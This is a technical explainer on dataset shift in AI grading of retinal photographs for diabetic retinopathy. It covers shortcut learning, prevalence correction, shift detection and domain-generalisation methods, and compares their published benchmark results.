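Many machine-learning papers use the term covariate shift for any change in $P(x)$ that leaves $P(y\mid x)$ unchanged. That definition is too broad for a hospital that has to find the cause of a shift. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) shows that the same covariate shift can arise from several causal scenarios, and warns that a remedy for one kind of shift can fail when two kinds occur together.

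Shifts usually occur together. In *Data Homogeneity Effect in Deep Learning-Based Prediction of Type 1 Diabetic Retinopathy*, Lo, Kang and colleagues (2021) trained some networks to detect any retinopathy using 8,408 EyePACS images, mostly from people with type 2 diabetes, and others using 7,064 images from people with type 1 diabetes at a Taiwanese hospital. They then tested each network on both sets.

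| Training images | Mean AUC on EyePACS | Mean AUC on the type 1 images |
|---|---|---|
| EyePACS | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| Type 1 | 0.57 | 0.88 |

The networks trained on EyePACS did better on the unfamiliar Taiwanese patients than on their own test set. That probably means the Taiwanese images were easier, since specialists had removed the poor-quality ones. The patients were also about 30 years younger on average, so fewer would have had cataracts or other diseases of ageing. The type of diabetes, the cameras and the graders differed as well. Retinopathy was less common in the Taiwanese images, but a difference in prevalence alone would not change the AUC. The study can't show which of the other differences mattered most.

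### Shortcuts

A network learns whatever predicts the label in its training data, including marks left by a camera or a site. Suppose a hospital clinic takes 90% of the diseased photographs in a training set with camera A, and a screening service takes 90% of the healthy ones with camera B. A network that only recognised the camera would be right 90% of the time. If both cameras then photographed equal shares of healthy and diseased eyes, its accuracy would fall to 50%, and if the cameras swapped roles it would fall to 10%. A held-out test set from the same two sites would not reveal this shortcut, because it has the same link between camera and disease.

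*Disentangling representations of retinal images with generative models* (2024) describes a less obvious route, in which the camera is linked to a patient attribute such as ethnicity because different sites serve different communities. Looking at the photographs may not reveal this link. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, a network predicted patients' sex with an AUC of 0.93, although clinicians know of no distinct difference between male and female retinas.

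The best controlled evidence for device shortcuts here comes from photoacoustic imaging, which makes pictures from the sound tissue emits when it absorbs light. In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, researchers varied the correlation between device and disease. A classifier trained with a correlation of −0.5 did well on test data that kept or strengthened the correlation, but its AUC dropped sharply otherwise. A classifier trained without the correlation stayed stable.

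Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Fundus Image Classification via Ring-Based Retinal Vasculature Features*, tested how much several networks relied on features of the photograph other than lesions. One was RETFound, a vision transformer pretrained on about 1.6 million retinal images (not the RETFound-Green model that Tang used). The networks had to separate healthy, diabetic and glaucomatous eyes in a public dataset called FIVES. There, the circular image of the retina had a radius of about 990 to 996 pixels in healthy eyes, but about 975 to 985 in diseased ones. The position of the optic disc hardly differed between the groups, so the difference in radius probably came from photography or image processing rather than anatomy.

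Li and colleagues cropped all the photographs to the region the images had in common, then altered the background but not the vessels or optic disc.

| Images given to RETFound | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.927 |
| Cropped to a common field | 0.806 |
| Cropped, background contrast reduced | 0.763 |
| Cropped, background brightness standardised | 0.760 |
| Cropped, background colour standardised | 0.725 |
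| Cropped, colour, contrast and brightness all standardised | 0.682 |
| Cropped, detected lesions painted over | 0.803 |

The loss from cropping is the clearest sign of a shortcut, because the size of the circle has no clinical meaning. Three other networks lost 0.060 to 0.074 from the same step. The background results are harder to interpret, since the background contains real signs of disease as well as traces of the camera. The small effect of painting over lesions doesn't prove that RETFound ignored them, because the detection software may have missed some and the surrounding texture may still have revealed others. Li and colleagues made all these comparisons within FIVES, so the results don't show how much accuracy RETFound would lose at another site.

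Photographing the same patients with every camera is one way to break a link between camera and disease. *CauDR* (2023) calls this the straightforward intervention and proposes a training method that imitates it by altering existing photographs.

### Working through a change in prevalence

A change in prevalence is the only shift that can be corrected exactly. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) lists three reasons prevalence matters: it affects the calibration of the probabilities, the rule that turns them into decisions, and the assessment of performance. The paper is about endoscopy, but these reasons apply equally to retinal models.

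Take a model with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90. Its positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who really have the disease, depends on the prevalence $\pi$:

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{0.90\,\pi}{0.90\,\pi + 0.10\,(1-\pi)}$$

| Per 1,000 patients | 30% prevalence | 5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased and flagged | 270 | 45 |
| Healthy but flagged | 70 | 95 |
| Diseased but missed | 30 | 5 |
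| Positive predictive value | 0.79 | 0.32 |

In the second column, two out of three referrals are now false alarms, even though the model is no worse. A specialist clinic might reasonably conclude that the software had stopped working.

The model's probabilities also become too high. By Bayes' rule, the probability of grade $k$ for a photograph $x$ in the source data is

$$P_S(k\mid x) = \frac{P(x\mid k)\,P_S(k)}{P_S(x)}$$

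The same equation holds for the target, with $T$ in place of $S$. In a pure prevalence shift $P(x\mid k)$ is the same at both sites, as *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) sets out in its definition, so it cancels when one equation is divided by the other. What remains is a weight for each grade, $w_k = P_T(k)/P_S(k)$, and a step that makes the probabilities add up to one again:

$$P_T(k\mid x) = \frac{w_k\,P_S(k\mid x)}{\sum_j w_j\,P_S(j\mid x)}$$

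Suppose the model gives an eye a 0.60 probability of referable disease, and prevalence falls from 30% to 5%. The weight for disease is $0.05/0.30 = 0.167$ and the weight for no disease is $0.95/0.70 = 1.357$. The corrected probability is

$$\frac{0.167 \times 0.60}{0.167 \times 0.60 + 1.357 \times 0.40} = \frac{0.100}{0.643} \approx 0.16$$

Whether the clinic should also act on the corrected probability depends on how it chose its threshold. The correction preserves the order of the patients, so for a yes-or-no decision it has the same effect as moving the threshold. If the clinic keeps a threshold of 0.40 after correction, this is equivalent to using 0.84 on the old scale, and it will miss more disease. That may be right if 0.40 was a deliberate judgement about how likely disease must be to justify a hospital visit. If the clinic chose the threshold to reach a required sensitivity, it should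 keep applying it to the uncorrected probabilities, because a pure prevalence shift leaves sensitivity unchanged. It can still use the corrected probabilities to plan appointments.

The correction needs well-calibrated probabilities and the right source prevalence. If the developers balanced the grades during training, the source prevalence is the one in the balanced data, not the one at the hospital where the images came from.

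A model that receives a reduced copy of the photograph may need correcting for local disease prevalence, despite a theoretical objection. Most retinopathy grades come from photographs, so in Castro and colleagues' scheme a clinic with healthier patients has a population shift, which leaves $P(y\mid x)$ unchanged and needs no correction. This assumes that the model receives everything the grader did. A network that receives a 224-pixel copy has lost some of the detail, and what the full photograph probably showed depends on how common the disease is. A clinic can settle the matter by checking whether the corrected or uncorrected probabilities are better calibrated on a sample of graded local images.

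### Diagnosing a shift from unlabelled photographs

A hospital can look for most of these changes before anyone grades a local image. It needs a reference set of source photographs, the same preprocessing for both sites, and any available records of cameras, patient ages and referral routes.

Image quality is the easiest to compare. The share of photographs with poor focus, lighting or field should be measured separately for each camera. In *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) trained a five-grade model on photographs from EyePACS, the American screening organisation. Its accuracy was 0.89 on excellent images and 0.84 on adequate ones.

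A more general test is to train a second network to tell source photographs from target ones. If it does no better than chance on new images, it has found no difference. Photographs of one patient must not appear in both its training and test sets, or it may succeed by recognising individual eyes. Koch and colleagues tried this on a collection of 130,486 images, creating each change by restricting the target to one kind of patient or photograph. The table shows how often the test detected the change after training on 1,000 source and 1,000 target images.

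| Target contains only | 50 test images | 100 test images | 500 test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with other eye diseases | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Images of merely adequate quality | 47% | 81% | 100% |
| Women | 4% | 8% | 4% |

The test was set to give a false alarm 5% of the time, so the result in the last row is no better than chance. With 30,000 training images and 500 test images, the detection rate for women rose to 79%. A small clinic can therefore expect to find a large change in quality, but a negative result doesn't rule out a subtler one.

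Feature-distance tests avoid training a new classifier for each site. A pretrained backbone turns every photograph into features, and the test measures the distance between the average source and target features:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \left\lVert \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi(x_i^S) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\phi(x_j^T) \right\rVert^2$$

Here $\phi$ is the feature representation, and MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy. To judge whether the distance is larger than expected by chance, the analyst repeatedly shuffles the source and target images together and recalculates the distance each time.

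The grading model's own predictions give a third signal. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can compare the distribution of each grade's probability at the two sites. The predictions also allow an estimate of the new prevalence, though counting the flagged patients is not enough. At 5% prevalence, the model in the earlier example flags 14% of patients. If $q$ is the share flagged, the estimate is

$$\hat\pi = \frac{q + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1} = \frac{0.14 - 0.10}{0.80} = 0.05$$

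This works only if sensitivity and specificity have not changed. Suppose dust on a new lens lowers specificity to 0.80. The model then flags 23.5% of patients, and the same formula gives a prevalence of 17%. The clinic would mistake the effect of the dust for a higher rate of disease, and correcting the probabilities to match would raise them when they were already too high. Getting the class mix wrong can also harm methods that update the model during use.

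### Identifying the type of shift

*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) combines these tests to separate a change in prevalence from a change in the images. The method compares both predictions and features. If either differs, it estimates the target's class mix and resamples the source images to match. If the features now agree, prevalence explains the shift. If they still differ, the images have changed. In that case, the method reports both kinds of shift if resampling removed a difference in the predictions.

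For the class mix, they use an estimator that searches for the weights $w_k$ with which the target predictions reproduce the known source proportions. (Anyone implementing it from the paper should note that one equation prints this ratio upside down, and that the text defines prevalence shift with $P(y\mid x)$ held fixed where it should be $P(x\mid y)$.)

Roschewitz and colleagues tested their method on retinal photographs from EyePACS, APTOS and Messidor-2, where the task was to detect referable disease. They created image shifts by changing how many photographs came from each dataset. The method identified these shifts correctly every time with 250 target images, and combined image and prevalence shifts every time with 1,000. Pure prevalence shifts were harder to identify. Across retinal, chest and breast images, the average success rate was 85% with 500 images and 95% with 1,000. The perfect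 retinal scores are probably optimistic for a real clinic, because the three datasets differ in country, camera and quality all at once, while a hospital that changes one camera may produce a much smaller difference.

Shift detection also depends on the choice of backbone. Features from networks trained without labels detected image shifts better than features from the grading model, which learns to discard information that isn't useful for grading. This may partly explain why Koch and colleagues found a feature-distance test weaker than a source-versus-target classifier, although their version of the distance test also learned its own features and used smaller images.

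Unlabelled images provide information only about $P(x)$, so some changes can't be identified without labels, however many photographs the clinic collects. If two screening programmes photographed identical patients but graded them by different rules, their unlabelled data would be the same, and no test on the images could reveal the annotation shift. A change in how disease presents can also look like a change in prevalence, because both alter the mix of lesions. Roschewitz and colleagues say that their method can't distinguish a new population from a new camera. Patient and camera records can help distinguish them, as can photographs of the same eyes taken with both cameras.

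A detected shift is not necessarily harmful. In Koch and colleagues' data, five-grade accuracy was lower in patients with other eye diseases (0.84 against 0.87), but sensitivity for referable retinopathy was higher (0.82 against 0.58). A clinic with more of these patients would trigger the alarm, even though the model would miss a smaller share of referable disease there.

### A model that stopped finding retinopathy

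*A quantum-inspired cross-attention fusion network for multi-class eye disease classification* (Abinash and Krishnamoorthy, 2026) describes a network that sorts photographs into cataract, diabetic retinopathy, glaucoma and normal. On its own test set, the network detected all 165 eyes with retinopathy and produced no false positives, but it detected none of the cases in 457 outside photographs with retinopathy of grade 2 or above. It never gave retinopathy a probability above 0.17 in those photographs.

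The researchers blame the failure on differences in colour and disease severity between the datasets, since advanced disease dominated the training images. They then applied colour constancy, which removes an overall colour cast, and averaged the predictions over six augmented copies of each photograph. With these changes, sensitivity for retinopathy was 39.6% and specificity was 99.9%. They rightly treat this result as exploratory, because they chose the colour correction after seeing the failure.

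The paper's own figures suggest that the colour correction may have contributed little. With the six copies but no colour correction, accuracy on all 3,907 outside images was 0.8725. Adding the correction raised it to 0.8741, a net gain of about six images, and raised macro F1 only from 0.7146 to 0.7188. If the uncorrected version had still missed all 457 eyes with retinopathy, it would have needed to classify 98.8% of the other images correctly to reach 0.8725. In the network's own test set, accuracy on the same three classes was only 91.7%. Averaging the copies, or some other difference from the first evaluation, had therefore probably recovered much of the lost sensitivity before the colour correction was added. The paper doesn't give the sensitivity for each condition, so the share due to colour is unknown.

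A bigger problem is that every retinopathy image in the outside test set came from a preprocessed copy of Messidor-2, while every other image came from a collection called ODIR-5K. A failure to recognise retinopathy would therefore look the same as a failure to cope with Messidor-2 photographs. The training data also drew on a source that the paper calls the Ocular Recognition collection. If that is ODIR-5K, the classes that kept most of their sensitivity came from a source used in training, while retinopathy, whose sensitivity collapsed, came from a new one.

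A shortcut could explain both the perfect score and the collapse. If most of the retinopathy images in training came from one collection, the network could have learned to recognise that collection. This is hard to check because the dataset has no source identifiers, and the researchers acknowledge that images from one source may be in both the training and test sets. The AUC for retinopathy on the outside images was 0.988 after correction, but this could be misleading. Any score that separated Messidor-2 from ODIR-5K would also separate retinopathy from everything else, so the high AUC may not mean that a lower threshold would have solved the problem.

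Prior correction would have made this failure worse. Retinopathy made up 26% of the training images and 12% of the external ones, so the correct weights would have lowered probabilities that were already too low. Counting the network's first predictions to estimate the prevalence would have given a figure near zero.

Two checks would have narrowed down the cause. If the network had labelled many of the healthy eyes in Messidor-2 as cataract or glaucoma, the photographs would probably be the problem. Measuring sensitivity separately for grades 2, 3 and 4 would have shown whether severity was the cause, since the network should then miss moderate disease far more often than proliferative disease.

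## Training a model for sites it has not seen

A hospital can check for a shift once it has photographs from the new site, but developers often have to finish the model before then, without knowing which cameras, patients or graders the site will have. They can still train on more varied sources, alter the training images, add terms to the training loss, or start from a network pretrained on many retinal images. These measures are forms of domain generalisation, and they don't change how a clinic runs the finished model.

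### Plain training on pooled sources

Suppose the pooled images come from $M$ source domains, and domain $d$ has $n_d$ images out of a total of $N$. If $R_d(\theta)$ is the average loss on that domain for a network with parameters $\theta$, plain training minimises

$$R(\theta)=\sum_{d=1}^{M}\frac{n_d}{N}\,R_d(\theta)$$

When a developer pools datasets for training, each one counts in proportion to its size. DDR has 13,673 images and IDRiD has 516, so DDR gets about 26 times the weight, and a network can reach a low average loss while grading IDRiD images badly.

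Pooling datasets gives some protection against shortcuts. If diseased eyes are darker than healthy ones in one dataset and brighter in another, brightness predicts the grade poorly in the combined set. But pooling can create a shortcut if one dataset supplies most of the severe cases.

Even a plain baseline involves choices such as the input size, augmentation, training length and which checkpoint (saved version of the network) to keep. Developers have to make these choices using held-out source images. If they pick the checkpoint that scores best on the target, they have used labels that a new hospital would not have, and the reported score is too high.

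### Mixing styles

MixStyle alters the network's internal signals so that a photograph seems to come from a different camera. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Domain Generalization with MixStyle*. An early layer of a network turns a photograph into a stack of maps called channels, and the mean and standard deviation of each channel carry much of the image's style, including its colour and contrast. MixStyle takes two training images, $i$ and $j$, and gives the first a blend of both images' statistics:

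$$r_i'=\sigma_{\text{mix}}\,\frac{r_i-\mu(r_i)}{\sigma(r_i)}+\mu_{\text{mix}}$$

$$\mu_{\text{mix}}=\lambda\,\mu(r_i)+(1-\lambda)\,\mu(r_j),\qquad \sigma_{\text{mix}}=\lambda\,\sigma(r_i)+(1-\lambda)\,\sigma(r_j)$$

Here $r_i$ is the channel for image $i$, and $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. Suppose the channel has a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 for a Canon photograph, and a mean of 3.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0 for a Nikon photograph. With $\lambda=0.8$, the blended mean is 2.2 and the blended standard deviation is 0.6. A spot in the Canon photograph with a value of 2.5, one standard deviation above the mean, becomes 2.8. The Canon photograph keeps its original grade, so the network learns to give the same answer for a range of styles.

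The method assumes that these statistics reflect only style, not disease. That is doubtful for retinal images, because a channel that responds to haemorrhages will have a higher mean when there are many of them. Blending in the statistics of a healthy eye could then weaken real signs of disease without changing the label.

### Penalising differences between domains

A shortcut usually works better at some sites than at others, so it tends to produce unequal losses across the source domains. VREx, which Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, penalises that inequality directly:

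$$R_{\text{VREx}}(\theta)=\sum_{d=1}^{M}R_d(\theta)+\beta\,\mathrm{Var}\big(R_1(\theta),\dots,R_M(\theta)\big)$$

The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If one network has losses of 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0 on three datasets and another has a loss of 0.65 on each, the first is better on total loss alone, at 1.80 against 1.95. But the variance of its losses is 0.087, so with $\beta=10$ its VREx score is 2.67. The second network's losses are equal, so its score stays at 1.95, which makes it the better network under VREx.

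Losses can also differ simply because one dataset has clearer photographs, more healthy eyes or more consistent graders. The penalty can then make the network perform worse than it could on the easy data. With only one source domain, the variance is zero and VREx reduces to plain training.

### Looking for flat minima

SWAD (Cha, Chun and colleagues, 2021) needs no information about which site each image came from. It relies on the idea that the best parameter values shift slightly when the data change. A small shift raises the loss much more if the loss is steep around the trained values than if it is nearly flat there. For example, suppose a model has one parameter, and its best value at the new site is 0.5 away from the trained value. A loss that grows as ten times the squared distance rises by 2.5, while one that grows as a tenth of the squared distance rises by only 0.025.

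To find a flat region, SWAD averages the network's parameters over many training steps:

$$\bar{\theta}=\frac{1}{e-s+1}\sum_{t=s}^{e}\theta_t$$

The loss on held-out source images determines the first step $s$ and the last step $e$, so that the average excludes early steps, when the network is still improving quickly, and late steps, when it has begun to overfit. Averaging produces a single network that takes no more computation to run than the original.

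### Separating disease from domain

DECO uses the same statistics as MixStyle, but swaps them between images. Xia, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains in Diabetic Retinopathy with Disentangled Representations*, treat the normalised signal as disease information and its mean and standard deviation as domain information. They then attach one image's disease features to another image's domain features:

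$$z(r_i)=\frac{r_i-\mu(r_i)}{\sigma(r_i)},\qquad r'=\sigma(r_j)\,z(r_i)+\mu(r_j)$$

The new signal keeps the grade of image $i$. Xia and colleagues accept that this split is imperfect and may put subtle lesions in the domain part. They therefore blend each image's disease features with the average for its grade across all source datasets, and blend the image's mean and standard deviation with the averages for its dataset. Rare grades and small datasets get special weights in this step. Another loss term pulls the altered features towards those of the original photograph and away from those of other photographs.

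Averaging over a dataset removes the lesions of any one eye, but the average still reflects how much disease the dataset contains. If one source comes from a hospital clinic and another from community screening, their averages could differ partly because the hospital's patients are sicker, and DECO would treat that difference as domain noise.

### How GDRNet works

Che and colleagues designed GDRNet specifically for retinopathy grading. They argue that changes in colour are only part of the problem, because datasets also differ in image faults, in the lesions that typically accompany each grade, and in the number of examples of each grade.

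GDRNet deals with faults in photographs by simulating them. It adjusts brightness, contrast, saturation, hue and sharpness, and it can add a halo, a hole, spots or blur. It applies each change with a 50% chance and at a random strength, so the network rarely receives the same version of a photograph twice.

The training loss then changes over time. For image $i$, it is

$$L_i=-(1-\alpha)\log p_y-\alpha\log\frac{\exp(f_i\cdot f_{j(i)}/\tau)}{\sum_{a\neq i}\exp(f_i\cdot f_a/\tau)}$$

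The first term is the usual grading loss, where $p_y$ is the probability of the true grade. The second is a contrastive loss, where $f_i$ is the feature vector of the heavily altered photograph, scaled to length one, and $f_{j(i)}$ is that of a lightly altered copy. The sum runs over all other images and copies in the batch, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss separates them. To lower this term, the network has to make two versions of one photograph similar and keep other photographs apart, including those with the same grade.

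At the start of training $\alpha$ is 1, so the network learns only to match versions of a photograph, without using the grades. Over 100 passes through the data, $\alpha$ falls steadily to 0, leaving only the grading loss. Che and colleagues argue that grading loss alone squeezes all eyes of one grade into a tight cluster, which may leave no room for the different-looking cases at another hospital.

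GDRNet also gives more weight to rare combinations of dataset and grade. If $q_c^d$ is the share of training images with grade $c$ in domain $d$, the weight is

$$w_c^d=\frac{\sum_{d'}\sum_{k}(q_k^{d'})^{\beta}}{(q_c^d)^{\beta}}$$

With $\beta=1$, a combination with 10 images gets 100 times the weight of one with 1,000, so a few odd photographs could dominate training. Che and colleagues use $\beta=0.5$, which reduces the ratio to 10. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the one in VREx.)

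### The 2023 results

On GDRBench, their benchmark of public datasets, GDRNet clearly outperformed plain training in both tests.

| Test | Measure | Plain training | GDRNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-domain-out, six targets | AUC | 0.759 | 0.826 |
| | Accuracy | 43.8% | 52.5% |
| | Macro F1 | 0.373 | 0.435 |
| Training on one dataset | AUC | 0.671 | 0.734 |
| | Accuracy | 40.2% | 46.7% |
| | Macro F1 | 0.273 | 0.322 |

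Che and colleagues also tested each component alone. The colour and sharpness changes alone raised the leave-one-domain-out AUC from 0.759 to 0.793, as did the changing loss alone. The simulated faults and the new weights each raised it by only about 0.01. The full system had the highest AUC, but three partial combinations graded more images correctly, with accuracies of 53.1% to 55.6%.

The averages do not show that GDRNet was less accurate than plain training when IDRiD was the target dataset (40.3% against 50.0%), although its AUC was slightly higher. Che and colleagues suggest that IDRiD is too small to show the variety of disease that GDRNet is meant to handle. That may explain why GDRNet did not improve accuracy, but not why accuracy fell by almost 10 percentage points.

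Training on one dataset produced some very poor models. When FGADR was the only source, the model with plain training graded 5.6% of the test images correctly and GDRNet 7.5%. Random guessing among five grades would be right about 20% of the time, so both models were probably grading many healthy eyes as diseased. MixStyle had a mean AUC of 0.540 when trained on one dataset, compared with 0.768 when it had several to mix.

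DECO later scored higher than GDRNet in both tests, with an AUC of 0.837 under leave-one-domain-out and 0.750 after training on one dataset. However, the figures for plain training and GDRNet in Xia and colleagues' main comparison are identical to those of Che and colleagues. Xia and colleagues seem to have taken them from the earlier paper, so any weakness in its baseline also affects their comparison.

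### The 2026 re-run

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Look at What Matters*, compared their own model with plain training and thirteen other methods, all fourteen of which were tested with the same preprocessing. They used the leave-one-domain-out test. Nearly all the methods used Swin-T, a small vision transformer, as the backbone. The table gives means over six targets and three training runs.

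| Method | QWK | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training, Swin-T | 0.710 | 59.8% | 0.499 |
| Plain training, ResNet-50 | 0.709 | 60.4% | 0.473 |
| SWAD | 0.715 | 59.8% | 0.500 |
| GDRNet | 0.715 | 59.0% | 0.474 |
| MixStyle | 0.720 | 60.3% | 0.504 |
| DECO | 0.720 | 61.3% | 0.500 |
| VREx | 0.725 | 60.5% | 0.488 |
| Zhang and colleagues' lesion-prototype model | 0.761 | 61.8% | 0.511 |

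GDRNet's advantage over plain training had almost disappeared. Its QWK was 0.005 higher, less than plain training's standard deviation of 0.006 between runs, and its accuracy and macro F1 were slightly lower. VREx had the best QWK among the existing methods, but it beat plain training on only four of the six targets and did worse on FGADR and DeepDRiD. ERM++, which its developers presented as an improved form of plain training, came last with a QWK of 0.679.

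### Why the studies disagree

The choice of metric can't explain all of the difference. Che and colleagues reported AUC and Zhang and colleagues reported QWK, but both also reported accuracy and macro F1. The studies share five targets, if "Messidor" refers to the same images in both. The next table shows the average scores over those five.

| Method | Accuracy, 2023 | Accuracy, 2026 | Macro F1, 2023 | Macro F1, 2026 |
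|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training, ResNet-50 | 45.3% | 58.5% | 0.376 | 0.464 |
| GDRNet | 53.8% | 57.1% | 0.435 | 0.470 |

GDRNet improved a little between the two studies, while plain training's accuracy rose by 13 percentage points. The difference between them changed mostly because the baseline was stronger. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure AUC, so GDRNet may still rank patients better than plain training does.

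Plain training did about as well with ResNet-50 as with Swin-T, so the newer backbone doesn't explain the stronger baseline either. Switching backbones could still have hurt GDRNet, which Che and colleagues developed with ResNet-50 and Zhang and colleagues ran with Swin-T.

More training data probably helped. The 2026 test replaced RLDR with DDR, which has more images than APTOS, Messidor-2, IDRiD and DeepDRiD combined. Models tested on any other dataset were therefore trained partly on DDR, whereas Che and colleagues left it out of their leave-one-domain-out test. Resolution may also matter. Zhang and colleagues resized the images to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, which preserves many small lesions. Che and colleagues' table of training settings doesn't give an input size, so the effect of resolution is hard to judge.

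Tuning is the other possible explanation. Che and colleagues trained all the comparison methods with the same learning rate, batch size and number of epochs, although these methods may need different settings. They changed GDRNet's $\tau$ from 0.1 in the first test to 0.01 in the second. Zhang and colleagues don't say how they tuned the rival methods, so their comparison may be unfair in the same way. They also list DECO as having no public code and rebuilt it from the paper, although Xia and colleagues' abstract gives an address for the code. DECO's score in the re-run may therefore understate the original's performance.

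Researchers outside medicine had already found that specialised methods lose most of their advantage against a fair baseline. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) introduced a test bed called DomainBed and gave every method the same random search over its settings. No method beat plain training by more than about one percentage point on average. The datasets contained digits, drawings and photographs of ordinary objects and animals, so the size of the effect may differ for retinas. Still, anyone judging a new grading method should check that its developers trained the plain baseline themselves, on the same images at the same resolution, and tuned it as thoroughly as their own model.

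### A model that grades from lesion prototypes

Zhang and colleagues' own model stands out because it scored 0.051 above plain training and beat it on all six targets. Its main difference from the other methods is that it must base its grade on a short list of local patterns that training encourages to represent lesions, whereas an ordinary network can use anything in the photograph.

The backbone first produces a feature vector for each small patch of the retina, at a fine and a coarse scale. The model compares each vector with a set of prototypes, which are learned vectors that each stand for a recurring local appearance. The fine scale has eight lesion prototypes and the coarse scale has six, and each scale also has eight background prototypes. If $F_i$ is the feature vector at location $i$ and $p_j$ is prototype $j$, the share of that location assigned to the prototype is

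$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(-\lVert F_i-p_j\rVert^2/\tau)}{\sum_{j'}\exp(-\lVert F_i-p_{j'}\rVert^2/\tau)}$$

The shares at each location add up to one, so lesion and background prototypes compete for it.

The model learns to detect lesions from image grades rather than lesion outlines, an approach known as multiple instance learning. A healthy retina should contain no lesions, so training penalises the model if the average of its strongest lesion responses in a grade 0 image is above 0.2. A retina of grade 2 or above must contain some, so training penalises an average below 0.5. Another penalty stops the model from marking most of the retina as diseased. Grade 1 images are exempt from the first two penalties because their microaneurysms may be too small to detect at the resolution of the features.

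For each lesion prototype $k$, the model averages the strongest responses into a presence score $x_k$ between 0 and 1. It then adds the 14 scores, each with a positive weight $w_k$, and compares the total with four ordered thresholds:

$$s=\alpha\sum_{k=1}^{14}w_kx_k,\qquad P(y>r)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s-\theta_r)}},\quad r=0,1,2,3$$

Here $\alpha$ is a learned scale. Suppose the total $s$ is 2 and the thresholds are 0, 1, 3 and 5. The probabilities of exceeding grades 0, 1, 2 and 3 are then 0.88, 0.73, 0.27 and 0.05. Subtracting neighbouring values gives about 0.12, 0.15, 0.46, 0.22 and 0.05 for grades 0 to 4. The most likely grade is 2, and the probability of referable disease is 0.73.

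This makes it easy to see which prototypes raised the grade. But the scoring step ignores where the lesions are, and at the fine scale each score uses only the 16 strongest of about 16,000 locations. The scoring step can't directly count 20 haemorrhages in each quadrant, as the rule for grade 3 requires, although the backbone's features may capture some of this information.

Two further measures aim to make the responses more reliable. The first uses a slowly updated copy of the network, called the teacher, which processes the clean photograph while the main network processes a blurred, noisy or low-resolution version. Training encourages the two to produce the same lesion features and grade. The second penalises a prototype that responds at the same coordinates across many images, since lesions occur in different places.

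### Where the improvement came from

Zhang and colleagues removed or replaced one part at a time and retrained the model.

| Version | QWK | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.761 | 61.8% |
| Without the penalty on repeated coordinates | 0.756 | 62.0% |
| Without the training on degraded images | 0.749 | 60.7% |
| Without competition between lesions and background | 0.740 | 58.6% |
| Without the lesion rules based on grade | 0.737 | 57.9% |
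| Ordinary neural-network head in place of the weighted sum | 0.715 | 59.6% |

Replacing the final scoring step removed nearly all of the gain over plain training. That step has only 19 parameters, so it may be less able to learn quirks of the source datasets. It also treats the grades as an ordered scale, which should improve QWK because QWK penalises large errors. The study doesn't include plain training with the same ordered thresholds, so the contribution of the lesion prototypes remains unclear. The model's lead is smaller in accuracy than in QWK, which is consistent with it mostly avoiding large errors. On DDR, its QWK was higher than with plain training (0.777 against 0.737), but its accuracy was lower (65.4% against 67.9%).

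The lesion maps support Zhang and colleagues' explanation on some datasets but not on others. On IDRiD, the model's responses separated microaneurysms from other retinal tissue with an AUC of 0.859, compared with 0.624 for a standard method of mapping what a plain network used. On FGADR, the model's AUC was only 0.532 for microaneurysms and 0.554 for haemorrhages. Yet the model gained most over plain training on FGADR, with a QWK of 0.551 against 0.462. FGADR's annotators drew larger outlines around microaneurysms than IDRiD's did, and a more forgiving test raised the two AUCs to 0.723 and 0.742. But the haemorrhage outlines were about as large as in IDRiD, so outline size can't explain the poor result for those lesions.

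The same lesion rules also raised the mean QWK of five older prototype models from 0.355 to 0.624. But even the best of these models reached only 0.687, still below plain training.

Poor image quality reduced the model's performance only slightly. On three datasets, blur lowered its QWK by 0.004 and halving the resolution lowered it by 0.003, compared with 0.053 and 0.059 for a model with plain training. Without training on degraded images, its QWK fell by more than the plainly trained model's, so the protection comes from training on the same kinds of fault. It may not extend to other faults, such as a badly placed field.

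Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the models relied on shortcuts. They trained the models on source photographs with an added marker linked to moderate or worse disease, then reversed the link in the test images. The table shows the change in QWK between the original and reversed link.

| Model | Marker outside the retina, APTOS | Outside, DDR | Inside the retina, APTOS | Inside, DDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
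| Plain training | −0.192 | −0.157 | −0.179 | −0.167 |
| DECO | −0.210 | −0.220 | −0.231 | −0.230 |
| Lesion-prototype model | 0.000 | −0.001 | −0.262 | −0.199 |

The model ignored markers outside the retina because a mask excluded them from its scores. When Zhang and colleagues used a cruder mask that let the marker through, QWK fell by 0.245 on APTOS and 0.333 on DDR. When the marker was inside the retina, where masking could not help, the model's performance fell more than that of a plainly trained model on both datasets. Adding the marker changed the model's predicted grade in about half of the images, compared with about a quarter for the plainly trained model. A prototype that its developers call a lesion prototype can learn to respond to any mark that occurs with disease in the training data.

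### Pretraining on retinal photographs

Starting with better features might help more than adding another loss term. Che and colleagues started from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs. RETFound, which Li and colleagues tested for shortcuts, was pretrained on retinal images. The original version was trained to reconstruct hidden patches of each image, a method that can use huge collections without anyone grading them. If those collections cover many cameras and patients, the features might transfer better to unseen sites.

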